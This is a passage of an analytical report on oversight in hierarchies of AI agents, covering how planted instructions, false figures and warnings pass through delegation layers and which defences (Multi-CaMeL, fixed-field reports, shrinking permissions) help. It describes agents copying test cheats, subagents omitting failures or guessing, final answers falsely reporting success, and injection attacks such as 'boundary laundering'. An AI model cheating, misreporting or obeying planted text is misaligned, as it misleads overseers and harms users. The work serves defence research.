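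A cleaner test of whether an agent weighs evidence or simply defers would vary how reliable its own evidence is while keeping its predecessors' answers the same. Only an agent that weighs evidence would disagree with them once its own evidence was strong enough. Neither Vaid nor Hashemi and colleagues ran this test, but Vaid's results differ sharply between models. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

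## Warnings and findings lost on the way up

An agent that screens what it receives can stop a planted claim, but it also stops some accurate findings, and sometimes reports that an attack has happened. Sah and Stiglitz studied this trade-off in human organisations, where people sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones (*The Architecture of Economic Systems*, 1986). The way an organisation combines their decisions affects how often it makes each mistake.

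### Approval in series or in parallel

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), a shorter paper by the same economists, gives the simplest case. A reviewer approves a good item with probability p and a bad one with a lower probability q. If n reviewers must all approve, good items pass with probability p^n and bad ones with probability q^n. If one approval is enough, the probabilities are 1 − (1 − p)^n and 1 − (1 − q)^n. The table uses p = 0.9 and q = 0.3.

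| Arrangement | Bad items that pass | Good items that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 90% |
| Three in series, all must approve | 2.7% | 73% |
| Three in parallel, one approval is enough | 66% | 99.9% |
| Committee of three, two must approve | 22% | 97% |
| Two pairs, both members of either pair must approve | 17% | 96% |

A chain of delegation works in series, because a finding reaches the root agent only if every layer passes it on. The committee and the two pairs both do better than a single reviewer on both good and bad items. Sah and Stiglitz show that an organisation could screen perfectly by repeating mixtures like the two pairs often enough, if not for the cost of so many reviewers.

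A second layer in series stops a further q(1 − q) of the bad items, here 21%, and discards p(1 − p) of the good ones, here 9%. Whether this helps depends on how common bad items are. If 100 of 10,000 reports are poisoned, the second layer stops 21 of them and discards 891 sound reports, so it is worth adding only if a poisoned report does more damage than 42 sound ones do good. A third layer stops about six more poisoned reports and discards another 802 sound ones, which raises the threshold to 127 sound reports. Stopping an instruction to leak a customer database might justify losing that many, but stopping a doubtful figure for a bus's range probably wouldn't.

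### Reviewers that fail together

These figures assume that reviewers err independently. Suppose that one bad item in ten fools every layer, while each of the rest has an independent 30% chance of passing each layer. Three layers then let through 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027, or about 12% of bad items. Adding more layers cannot bring this below 10%, but each one still discards good items. Someone who tested a single layer would measure a pass rate of 37% and, assuming independence, wrongly predict that only 5% of bad items get through three.

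Layers that run the same model are likely to share such blind spots, but different models also share some. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike if the models came from the same developer, had the same base architecture, or were more accurate.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge the same claims. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

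p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

They tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The benefit is small because, by the formula, two reviewers that each pass 30% of bad items jointly pass 17% at a correlation of 0.36 and 14% at 0.26, compared with 9% if their errors are independent. A slightly less accurate partner can easily cancel the gain from lower correlation.

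Larger panels have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. By a standard formula, k judges with an average error correlation r are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The study counted the answer most of 100 people had chosen as correct, and people disagreed about many of the items, so some shared errors may be a consistent difference in interpretation.

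That explanation is less plausible for legal questions with fixed answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one model gave the right answer to 98% of the questions, but the vote often discarded it.

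A checker from a different model family may still help when the root agent needs to be corrected. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, the root agent continued to prefer the risky response in 24.0% of tasks when the correction came from the same model family, and in 3.3% when it came from another. This difference may reflect how much weight the root agent gives each source as well as how independent their errors are.

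Changing models helps less when a worker and its checker read the same source. In one run of that benchmark, both deleted a file that the final answer never mentioned. They had read the same poisoned page, and all four available subagents ran MiniMax-M2.5, so the check gave the attack a second chance to succeed instead of providing an independent opinion. The root agent could learn of the deletion only from its subagents because the benchmark barred it from inspecting the files. The benchmark gave one subagent the injected goal, so the run shows how a check can fail but not how often.

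### Screening out the alarm

Suppose a subagent notices a hidden instruction in a bus operator's test results and mentions it in its report. If each layer treats this warning as a good item and passes it with probability 0.9, it has a 73% chance of getting through three layers. But every layer might instead treat it like the attack, because it doesn't help answer the council's question and has to describe or quote the text that a filter is meant to stop. Its chance would then fall to 2.7%. The root agent would receive almost none of the attacks or warnings, and its reports would look the same as if nobody had attacked.

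No one has measured how well such warnings survive several layers of delegation. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) lists a summariser that drops a critical warning as one way multi-agent systems can fail, but gives no rate. The transmission chains suggest that warnings are easily lost. Saha's summaries usually left out facts unrelated to the task, and hedges in Ghafouri and Ferrara's library article had half-lives of only one to three steps.

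Runs from the benchmark by Mao and colleagues show several ways a warning can be lost even at a delegation depth of one. In one run, the user wanted notes on the market for AI chips, and the source page contained an instruction to change a phone number in a contacts file. One subagent correctly warned the root agent that the instruction was an injection. Another subagent had already changed the number, but the root agent did not act on the warning and asked that same subagent to write the notes. The notes were good, and the final answer presented the task as complete, but nobody checked the contacts file.

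In another run, a subagent installed an untrusted add-on, then inspected its files and found that they sent data to outside servers. The subagent refused to use the add-on and built a safe local alternative. This finding never affected the main conversation. The final answer reported a successful installation, and the malicious add-on remained in place alongside the alternative.

A warning can also disappear for a technical reason. In a third run, the root agent told one subagent to inspect an archive and another to install it. The inspector hit a usage limit and never returned a result, but the installer went ahead. The root agent then checked only that the installed files existed.

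Whether the root agent could see a safer response than the risky one depended heavily on the program that ran the agents and carried their reports. Across the benchmark, a safer response was visible to the root agent in 65.6% of tasks under OpenCode, 51.3% under Pi and 20.0% under OpenClaw. The OpenClaw figure held even when the program had started every subagent that the root agent requested.

Consulting more subagents brought the root agent more warnings about the risky response, but also more apparent support for it. When the root agent had to consult all four subagents, evidence against the risky response appeared in 35.2% of tasks, up from 16.2% when it could choose whom to consult, and evidence for that response rose from 39.0% to 64.5%. Even with all four consulted, 48.8% of tasks produced no evidence against any response, so the root agent had no sign that something might be wrong.

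### Failures that look like answers

A subagent can also fail to report that it didn't find something. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models released in 2025 to look up sets of simple facts, such as the release years of books and countries' economic growth. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web. In the others, a root agent sent the questions to subagents and saw only their final answers.

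A single agent and a root agent that had to delegate were each right 77% of the time on facts that predated the models' training cutoffs. On newer facts, the single agent was right 75% of the time and the delegating root agent 66%. This may be partly because subagents rarely reported obstacles. When a website refused access, single agents answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% for root agents that had to delegate and 52% for those that could choose whether to delegate. Some of this gap may reflect harder questions, since the affected questions differed between arrangements and subagents met blocked pages more often.

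For example, on one growth question, the root agent told its subagent to use the World Bank's website, which the subagent could not open. The subagent didn't report this, so the root agent kept sending requests that ran into the same problem. A single agent would have seen that the site wouldn't open and could have tried another source.

Telling subagents to report every page they couldn't open raised GPT-5's accuracy on the growth questions from 35% to 44% when it had to delegate, still far below the 89% it reached as a single agent. With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, accuracy fell from 73% to 64%. Reporting failures is therefore not enough if the root agent doesn't handle the reports well.

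Subagents also failed to report evidence that their brief was mistaken. Asked about a 2026 novel called *The Calamity Club*, a root agent assumed it was a film and told its subagent to find the release year. The subagent found the correct book three times in its search results, but it never reported this and instead guessed 1913, which the root agent adopted as its answer.

Root agents sometimes discard correct findings too. One received the right publication year for a novel, 2016, and overruled it because it remembered the year as 2022. But root agents openly challenged only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers, so in these experiments findings were more likely to be lost before they reached the root agent than after.

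### Bad news in human offices

Human organisations have long had trouble getting information to the top. The economist Gordon Tullock spent nine years in the US Foreign Service. According to Econlib, an online economics library, he drew on that experience in *Bureaucracy*, where he analysed how officials' surroundings shape the information they pass on. He assumed that people act on self-interest and incentives.

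Training may give subagents a similar habit, even though they have no careers to protect. A model rewarded for finished answers might well guess, as the subagent that answered 1913 did, rather than report that it found nothing. This is speculation, because Stojanovska and colleagues did not study how training affected the models' behaviour.

The number of layers can change what people pass on. According to Reitzig and Maciejovsky, information economists expect middle managers in taller hierarchies to pass more suggestions upward so that the company doesn't miss good ones, while organisational psychologists expect them to pass fewer because they fear being judged and feel they have little control. Either effect would violate Sah and Stiglitz's assumption that a reviewer's pass rates stay fixed. Similarly, a subagent told that two more layers will check its work might become less careful, or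 include more doubtful findings and leave the decision to others.

Instructions also lose some of their effect on the way down. Oliver Williamson's 1967 model of firm size assumes that each layer carries out only a fraction of what the layer above intended. The fractions multiply, and the resulting shortfall, which economists call control loss, limits how large a firm can grow. A hierarchy of agents is prone to loss in both directions, because a subagent may misunderstand its brief and its superior may then leave out part of what the subagent found.

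### What each tier costs

He put numbers on both losses. He counts tiers of agents, so a single agent is one tier and a root agent with subagents is two. With d tiers, findings pass through d summaries and d − 1 briefs. The earlier formula for survival under crowding therefore gains a factor for m, the chance that an agent understands its brief:

C^d · m^(d−1) · N^(1−x).

As before, N is the number of findings at the bottom, C is survival without competition and x is the strength of crowding. He estimated C at 0.571, m at 0.939 and x at 0.34. Each added tier therefore keeps 0.571 × 0.939, or about 54%, of what would otherwise arrive. Two tiers keep 54% of the findings that a single agent would use, three keep 29% and four keep 15%. With 64 findings at the bottom, a single agent would use about nine, two tiers about five and three tiers between two and three. Dividing the work doesn't reduce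 the loss from crowding, because the factor N^(1−x) is the same at every depth. Reducing that loss is a common reason for delegating.

The estimate of C comes from logs of a research agent, not from a hierarchy. It uses 16,082 points where the agent received search results and wrote its next turn. A result counted as kept if that turn included its web address or distinctive words from its title. In the 550 cases with only one result, the agent kept it 57.1% of the time. A subagent may keep far more, because it writes its report to pass on findings. If C were 0.9, hierarchies with two, three and four tiers would keep about 85%, 71% and 60% of what a single agent keeps.

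A result is also recorded as lost if the agent had no use for it. Discarding irrelevant search results is part of a research agent's job, so the estimated survival rate is probably too low for findings that matter to the answer. It may be closer for warnings, which are also irrelevant to the question as asked. If a warning survived each hop at the measured rate of 0.571, it would have a 19% chance of reaching a root agent three hops away.

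The estimate of m comes from 1,012 runs of multi-agent systems in which annotators had marked whether any agent went off target. He inferred from the number of handoffs in each run that about one brief in sixteen fails. Nearly all the useful variation came from one of the five systems, and runs that go wrong tend to produce extra handoffs. The model also treats a misunderstood brief as a total loss, although a confused subagent often returns something useful. He therefore regards the penalty for depth as an upper bound.

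### A cleaner root with fewer clues

On these numbers, a single agent always delivers the most findings. The argument for depth is still that it gives the root agent a cleaner context. If each item has a probability ε of being wrong, that context stays clean with probability (1 − ε)^(N^(1/d)) in a system of d tiers. He multiplies this probability by the number of findings delivered for an overall score. The table gives these scores for 100 findings and an error rate of 2%, with the single agent's yield set to 1.

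| Tiers | Findings kept | Chance that the root's context stays clean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 13% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 82% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 91% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 94% | 0.14 |

Two tiers (a delegation depth of one) score best here, and three (a depth of two) would score best with 10,000 findings. In an analysis by He that uses error rates and task sizes from real coding sessions, two tiers are optimal for a typical session and three for the largest 1%.

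This optimum depends heavily on the assumption that a single wrong item ruins the task. If each wrong item removed only a tenth of the answer's value, the single agent would score 0.82 and two tiers 0.53. He acknowledges that the assumption is too harsh for ordinary errors, since one wrong fact in a long context usually doesn't ruin the task. The assumption is more reasonable for an injected goal, because one instruction that takes over the root agent can do as much damage as a hundred.

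The protection also has a drawback that the score doesn't measure. Discarding a subagent's context when it finishes keeps errors in that context from accumulating at the root, but it also removes the poisoned page, and any sign that the subagent followed it, from the agents' view. A root agent can therefore have a clean context while the files it is responsible for are damaged.

### How often agents delegate

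He compared the model with 7,244 sessions in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. Only 563 (7.8%) started a subagent, and no subagent started another. The score above would have recommended at least two tiers in 70.1% of the sessions.

Token use accounts for much of the difference. With the same token budget, two tiers deliver more findings than a single agent only when a task involves more than about 400 findings. Depending on the parameters, between 0.7% and 11.3% of sessions were large enough. The actual share falls within that range, but the range is too wide to confirm the model. Deeper hierarchies may also be absent because the software at the time didn't allow them.

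The agents did not seem to delegate to keep their context from filling up. They usually started subagents early in a session, if at all. After accounting for how long a session had been running, doubling the material in the root agent's context lowered the odds that it would delegate next by about 3%. Sessions differ in ways the logs don't capture, so this is evidence against a strong response to a full context, but it doesn't rule one out.

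When agents delegated, they started only one subagent about three quarters of the time. In those cases the root agent has no second report to compare with the first, so it is unlikely to learn of a warning that the subagent omits.

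## Structures and channels that keep oversight effective

Designers can help a root agent notice trouble by changing which agents read one another's output and what their reports may contain.

### Chain, star, tree and mesh

In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next. In a star, all workers report to one hub and don't read one another's work. A tree is a star whose workers have workers of their own. In a mesh, every agent reads every other agent's work. The table shows how far an attacker's text could travel in each structure and how much an overseer at the end or the top still sees.

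| Arrangement | A compromised worker can reach | A compromised hub can reach | The overseer still sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Every later agent, through one neighbour | No hub, but any middle agent can rewrite all that passes through it | The last agent's version |
| Star | The hub, and other workers only through it | Every worker and the final answer | Every worker's report |
| Tree | Its manager, and other agents only through that manager | A manager reaches its branch and its superior; the root reaches everyone | One merged report per branch |
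| Mesh | Every agent directly | No hub, but any agent has a hub's reach | Every message, though many may repeat one another |

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one worker agent faulty in each of six existing multi-agent systems, then tested the systems on coding, trick arithmetic, translation and judging answers. In some runs they rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, and in others they put errors into its messages. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones (where agents talk as equals) and 23.7% in linear ones. The order was the same with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

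The hierarchical systems were shallow, though. One had two debaters and a judge, and the other had four agents with a critic that gave the final result. Huang and colleagues attribute their resilience to the higher-level agent, which always saw several agents' answers to the same subtask. No agent summarised anything for another. The result is therefore good evidence that redundancy under a judge helps, but weak evidence that adding layers does.

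The comparison may also overstate the gap, because one linear and one flat system did only the coding task, where faulty agents caused the most damage, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks.

In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the number of links between agents. Six GPT-3.5 agents answered questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The researchers started with a fully linked group and removed links at random until only a chain remained. At each stage, they forced one agent to give a wrong answer to questions the group had got right, and measured how often the final answer flipped. The flip rate was up to 19% lower in the chain than in the fully linked group. But when they gave one agent the right answer to a question the group had got wrong, full linking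 raised the flip rate by 10.5%. Accuracy was highest with a moderate number of links.

So the chain was the best arrangement for stopping errors in one study and the worst in the other, probably because Shen's agents all answered the same question and each could disagree with the one before it. In Huang's linear systems, one agent wrote the code and a later one tested it, with no second program for comparison. Shen's attack test, which used GPT-4o, came closer to Huang's result. Hostile instructions in a single agent lowered the performance of chains and trees by up to 11.8%.

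### The hub as filter and weak point

A hub is the best place for a filter because every report passes through it and it can compare them all. For the same reason, a bad hub can mislead every worker, and no worker has another source to check it against.

Abedini and colleagues derive how much of a group's final average belief comes from an attacker who never gives way. Let N be the number of agents and ψ the weight that each honest agent ends up giving to others' views, with the rest going to its own initial belief. If the attacker is the hub, its share is

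1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N.

The formula has no term for how much the workers trust the attacker, because they read only the attacker. With ψ = 0.5, as in the earlier six-agent example, the share falls only from 58% to 51% when the hub has 64 workers. If the attacker is instead a worker, and an honest hub weighs all workers equally, the share falls from 23% to 2%. Adding honest workers therefore does little to reduce the influence of an attacker at the hub, though it greatly reduces that of an attacker among the workers.

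The dilution depends on equal weights. If the attacker's messages always got a fifth of the hub's attention, however many other agents reported, the attacker's share would level off at about 6%. The model also describes agents that keep discussing a question, so the exact figures don't apply to a hierarchy that reports once.

Huang and colleagues tested a faulty task-setter in two of their systems. In one, code accuracy was 25.3% with a faulty task-setter and 29.3% with a faulty worker. In the other, the figures were 22.0% and 26.8%, respectively. These differences of seven or eight problems out of 164 could be due to chance, but they are consistent with Xie's finding that a false notice spread much further from a hub than from a worker.

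An honest hub also has to compare the reports it receives. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports that in 53.1% of the agent logs it examined, the root agent accepted a single result without cross-checking it. This category is broad, and includes a case where the root agent planned four searches, ran none of them and answered from memory. Still, a root agent that skips its own searches probably doesn't compare its subagents' reports carefully.

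### Provenance that survives a hop

A hub is less exposed if it can tell its user's instructions from a stranger's text. CaMeL, a defence for single agents, does this by splitting the agent into two models. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program that fixes which tools the agent may use and when. A second model, which has no tools, processes web pages and emails while the program runs. Text planted in an email can corrupt a summary of that email, but it can't add a step to the program.

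*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this protection can fail between agents even if every agent has it. In the demonstration, a root agent asked one subagent for job applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. Both agents ignored the instruction. The root agent then briefed a second subagent to send a summary to a colleague, and pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into the brief. The second subagent treated the whole brief as its user's instruction, so it also sent the details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

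The proposed remedy, Multi-CaMeL, splits every brief into an instruction and a set of named values. The subagent's planning model receives the instruction and the names of the values, but not the values themselves. Software tracks where each value came from, passes that record to the subagent, and rejects any brief whose instruction depends on a tool's output.

Multi-CaMeL was tested on a benchmark in which a root agent directs two to four subagents, with five models and 949 attacks per model. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with Multi-CaMeL. Protecting the agents separately therefore accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and Multi-CaMeL prevented only about nine more successes in more than 4,700 attempts. The attacks were also too weak to test the best models, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without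 CaMeL.

On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running the CaMeL defence in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the planning model has to finish its program before it sees any data, so it can't add steps in response to results.

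In some of those failures, a subagent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or period returned data for a similar one, and the parent's program continued as if it had the right data. A root agent that read the subagent's report before deciding what to do next might have noticed the substitution.

The guarantee covers agents' actions but not the accuracy of their facts. A planted range figure would pass through Multi-CaMeL as ordinary data and could still determine the council's answer. Planted text can also influence which of the program's existing branches an agent takes. The current software misses some indirect dependencies, such as when the program sets a value only if an untrusted condition holds, so in practice an attacker may have more influence than the proof allows.

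### Reports with fixed fields

A system can also limit what a report contains. In *AgentSys*, a 2026 design for single agents, the main agent declares before each tool call which fields it needs and the type of each, such as number or text. A short-lived worker reads the raw output and fills in the fields. Software checks the completed fields, and only these enter the main agent's memory. *AgentSys* presents this as protection against both clutter and instructions that would otherwise stay in memory and influence later steps.

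The same approach would suit subagents' reports. A subagent reading bus test results could return the range in kilometres, the temperature, whether the heating was on, and the address of the source. The form would preserve the heating detail, which a free-text summary might drop.

A yes-or-no field carries one bit and a choice among eight options carries three bits, so neither has room for an instruction. Adding a free-text field brings back most of the danger. Fixed fields do more against injected goals than against false claims, because a false number still fits the form.

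A form can lose information that doesn't fit its fields. Zeng's small model, for example, lost up to a fifth of the facts in a brief when it first converted the text into labelled fields. Warnings are especially at risk, because a form with fields only for range has no place for "this page contained instructions addressed to me". A field with a few fixed codes would help, perhaps one for suspicious text, one for a page that wouldn't open and one for a brief that seems mistaken. A subagent that has obeyed an attacker may leave the field empty, so ordinary software should fill it in wherever it can, such as when a page fails to load.

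### Permissions that only shrink

Influence may grow or fade with depth, but designers can build a system so that authority shrinks as it is delegated. Under the rules in *DelegateGuard* (2026), an agent can give its subagent only data, operations and destinations that it has itself, for the same purpose or a narrower one. Each grant also allows fewer layers of delegation below it than the grant above did. Suppose an agent may summarise a confidential contract for the user and for internal readers. It can let a formatting subagent send text to the user, but if it tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the software blocks the grant before the subagent starts.

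*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that no agent in such a system can hold more authority than the root. At each step down the hierarchy, the new grant is no wider than its parent's, so if the parent's is no wider than the root's, neither is the new one. The proof assumes that software checks every grant and that each grant spells out what it allows, since a general label like "research access" is too vague to check. Shared limits also need joint accounting, so that two subagents can't both spend the last of the same budget.

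Other designs add ways to stop damage in progress. Each check in *AGENTCAP* (2026) covers the whole chain of grants, from the subagent back to the root, and rejects the chain if any grant is no longer valid. A root agent that discovers an attack could then revoke the permissions of running subagents, even if they still hold the planted instruction in memory. *Bounded Agents* gives each session a budget that covers irreversible effects, among other things, and can only decrease along the chain.

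These checks took about 0.22 milliseconds per hop in a test on 5,400 generated delegation chains, according to a technical report cited in *Access Control for Agentic AI*. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes two ways to narrow permissions. A central server can issue each narrower permission, or an agent can narrow its own digital token without contacting anyone.

Deciding what a task requires is harder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) considers it unsettled how to describe a task's scope precisely enough for software and clearly enough for users. A grant that is too narrow blocks legitimate work, but one that covers the task may also permit the attack, since an agent asked to tidy a folder needs permission to delete files. Permissions also don't prevent agents from accepting false information, so a subagent that can only read and report can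 still report a planted figure.

### Isolated siblings and narrow briefs

Sibling agents that are isolated from each other can't start an information cascade. If they answer the same question from different sources, their parent can also outvote one bad report. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on multi-agent systems, warns that agents may agree strongly even when their evidence is compromised or not independent. Software should therefore assign the sources as well as the agents. Isolation also makes recovery easier. According to another survey, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), an attack is much harder to undo once it has reached shared memory.

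Isolation also has a drawback, because agents that see only part of a task may not recognise that the whole is harmful. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to GPT-4o in different arrangements. The table shows how often each arrangement completed them.

| Arrangement | Browser tasks | Coding tasks | Desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
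| Single agent | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| Star with four specialists | 31% | 18% | 9% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16% | 43% | 16% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7% | 21% | 14% |

Each specialist in the browser star could perform only one type of action, such as clicking or scrolling, and saw only its own small step. In the mesh, every agent saw the full request and could refuse it. Delegation itself was not the problem, at least for browser tasks, since a root agent with a single general-purpose worker completed only 5% of them.

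No arrangement was safest on every type of task. The chain did worst on coding, perhaps because a harmful request looks like an ordinary specification once a design agent has written it up. The desktop figures differ by only a few of 44 tasks. The model also mattered, as GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the browser tasks in any arrangement and none of the coding tasks.

These tests used a malicious user rather than instructions planted in web pages, but a corrupted brief can hide its purpose in the same way. One remedy is to attach the user's original request, word for word, to every brief. A subagent could then notice that an instruction to change a phone number has nothing to do with the user's request about electric buses. Letting agents see one another's full history is less promising. When Hagag and colleagues tried it, harmful completions fell consistently in only one of six combinations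 of task type and arrangement, and rose in two.

### Overseers who read the evidence

An overseer can also read the leaf agents' logs directly instead of relying on reports passed up through the layers. If one of 64 leaves has read a poisoned page and the root agent opens eight of their logs at random, it has a 12.5% chance of opening the affected leaf's log, whatever the depth of the hierarchy. If four leaves are affected, the chance of opening at least one of their logs is 42%.

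Random sampling is a poor way to find a single bad page, though it will eventually expose an attack that recurs across many tasks. For a particular answer, it's better to check the claims on which the decision depends. If the council's answer depends on three figures, the root agent needs to open only three sources, however many pages its subagents have read, but the subagents must report where each figure came from.

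Huang and colleagues tested a more thorough kind of inspection. In a system of three agents, a faulty programmer lowered coding accuracy from 76.2% to 43.3%. Adding an inspector that read and corrected every message brought it back to 74.4%. Telling the existing agents to challenge one another instead brought it to 70.7%. Using both measures brought it to 75.0%, recovering 96% of the lost accuracy. These results probably overstate how well inspection works in general, because a program contains most of what an inspector needs to judge it, unlike a sentence about a bus's winter range.

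Reading is not always enough to catch errors, even in code. A comment saying a bug had been fixed could mislead all six systems into accepting code that was still wrong, but syntax errors did almost no harm in the one system that ran its code through a compiler. An overseer should therefore prefer checks that don't depend on anyone's description. In the benchmark run where two subagents deleted a file, the root agent saw only good reports, and an automatic list of changed files would have exposed the damage.

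Direct reading also brings the attacker's text one step closer to the agent with the most authority. A separate model without tools can read the text instead and return its verdict in fixed fields, or the system can keep the text away from the planning model, as CaMeL does. Either way, the root agent loses some of the context that made direct reading useful.

### Four defences on one system

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) combined several such measures in a system with a root agent and five specialists that analysed financial documents. They tried 14 types of attack, with 50 versions of each, on three older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and recorded the highest success rate among the three. They counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role.

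The defences were signed messages with a record of their origin, checks on all text entering or leaving an agent, tools limited to each agent's role, and a monitor for unusual communication patterns. The table shows the attack success rate for each entry point.

| Defence | User's input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Root agent's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to refuse only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
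| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks at each boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report an overall fall from 31.2% to 4.2%. The last row of the table averages 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types, so one of the published figures is slightly wrong, but the reduction is large either way.

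No single defence protected against every route of attack. Signing messages did nothing against poisoned tool results. A signature shows who sent a message, not whether its content is sound, so a subagent that unknowingly repeats a poisoned page still sends a validly signed report. Signing had a large effect on attacks through messages between agents, probably because those attacks had to imitate another sender or take an unauthorised route, so the effect may not carry over to ordinary reports. Limiting agents' tools stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but a third of the attacks through tool results still worked.

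The defences added 225 milliseconds to a run of about 4.8 seconds. False alarms may be a bigger problem than the delay, since the boundary check flagged 2.3% of legitimate content. If that rate applies independently to each of the 15 messages in a typical run, 29% of clean runs would have at least one message flagged.

### Adaptive attackers and deeper hierarchies

Neither Paul and Nandy nor Peters-Gill and colleagues tested attackers who adapt to the defence. Paul and Nandy reworked attacks that failed against the agents' original instructions, but then used the same fixed set against the new defences. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better, and cite a review in which such attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. The boundary check seems most vulnerable to adaptive attacks, because an attacker can probe the classifier it relies on with new wordings.

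Multi-CaMeL should hold up better against rewording because its rule depends on where text came from, not what it contains. An adaptive attacker would more likely exploit dependencies the software misses, or plant false facts instead of instructions.

Both systems also had only one layer of subagents. There is an argument that Multi-CaMeL's protection extends further down. The root agent's program and the instructions it sends depend only on trusted text. Each subagent's program therefore depends only on trusted text too, and the same reasoning applies to the subagents below it. No such argument supports Paul and Nandy's defences, and a larger hierarchy would give attackers more attempts. At the 4.6% success rate that remained for tool results, 15 independent attempts would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once.

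### A three-layer research system

Suppose the council's system has three layers below the root agent. Two topic agents handle costs and range. Each starts three question agents, such as one for the range at minus ten degrees, and each question agent starts three readers. That makes 26 subagents, 18 of them readers. The table lists what a cautious designer could change at each point.

| Where | Change | Quantity it lowers |
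|---|---|---|
| Page to reader | Readers can open assigned pages but can't change files or contact outsiders | Harm done at the bottom |
| Reader to question agent | Fixed fields with a source address; readers use different sources and can't see one another's answers | Survival rate of planted instructions, and the risk of a cascade |
| Question agent to topic agent | The tally of answers and any dissenting figure, with all sources | Gain from one false figure |
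| Topic agent to root agent | The root has a model without tools check the source of each decisive figure | Chance that a false figure reaches the answer |
| Every brief | The user's request word for word, retrieved text only as data, and narrower permissions | Number of agents that a corrupted brief affects |
| Reader directly to root agent | Fixed warning codes, which software delivers | Loss of warnings |

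As a rough example, suppose each source has an independent 5% chance of containing the attacker's false figure, except that in 1% of questions the attacker has reached every source. Each agent passes the figure on with probability 0.9. With one reader per question and no other changes, the false figure reaches the root agent 4.3% of the time. If the question agent adopts a figure only when at least two of its three readers report it, the rate falls to 1.3%. If the root agent's check then catches half of the remaining cases, the rate falls to 0.6%.

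More than 60% of that remainder comes from the questions where the attacker reached every source. A fourth reader or another layer would do little about those, but the council might benefit from asking a different kind of source, such as a bus operator in a similar climate.

The direct warning channel matters because summaries easily drop warnings, while software delivers a fixed code unchanged. The codes must stay fixed because letting the readers send free text to the root agent would give an attacker the shortest route to it.

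The design needs three times as many readers as a system with one reader per question. The vote can also discard a true finding that appears in only one source, so the dissenting figure is passed along with the tally. By He's estimates, a task this small would do better with a single layer of subagents. Most of the changes would work there too, and there would be fewer summaries in which findings could be lost.

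A compromised root agent could still defeat all of this, because it writes the answer. The software should therefore show the council the warning codes, the list of changed files and the sources of the decisive figures next to the answer, without passing them through the root agent.
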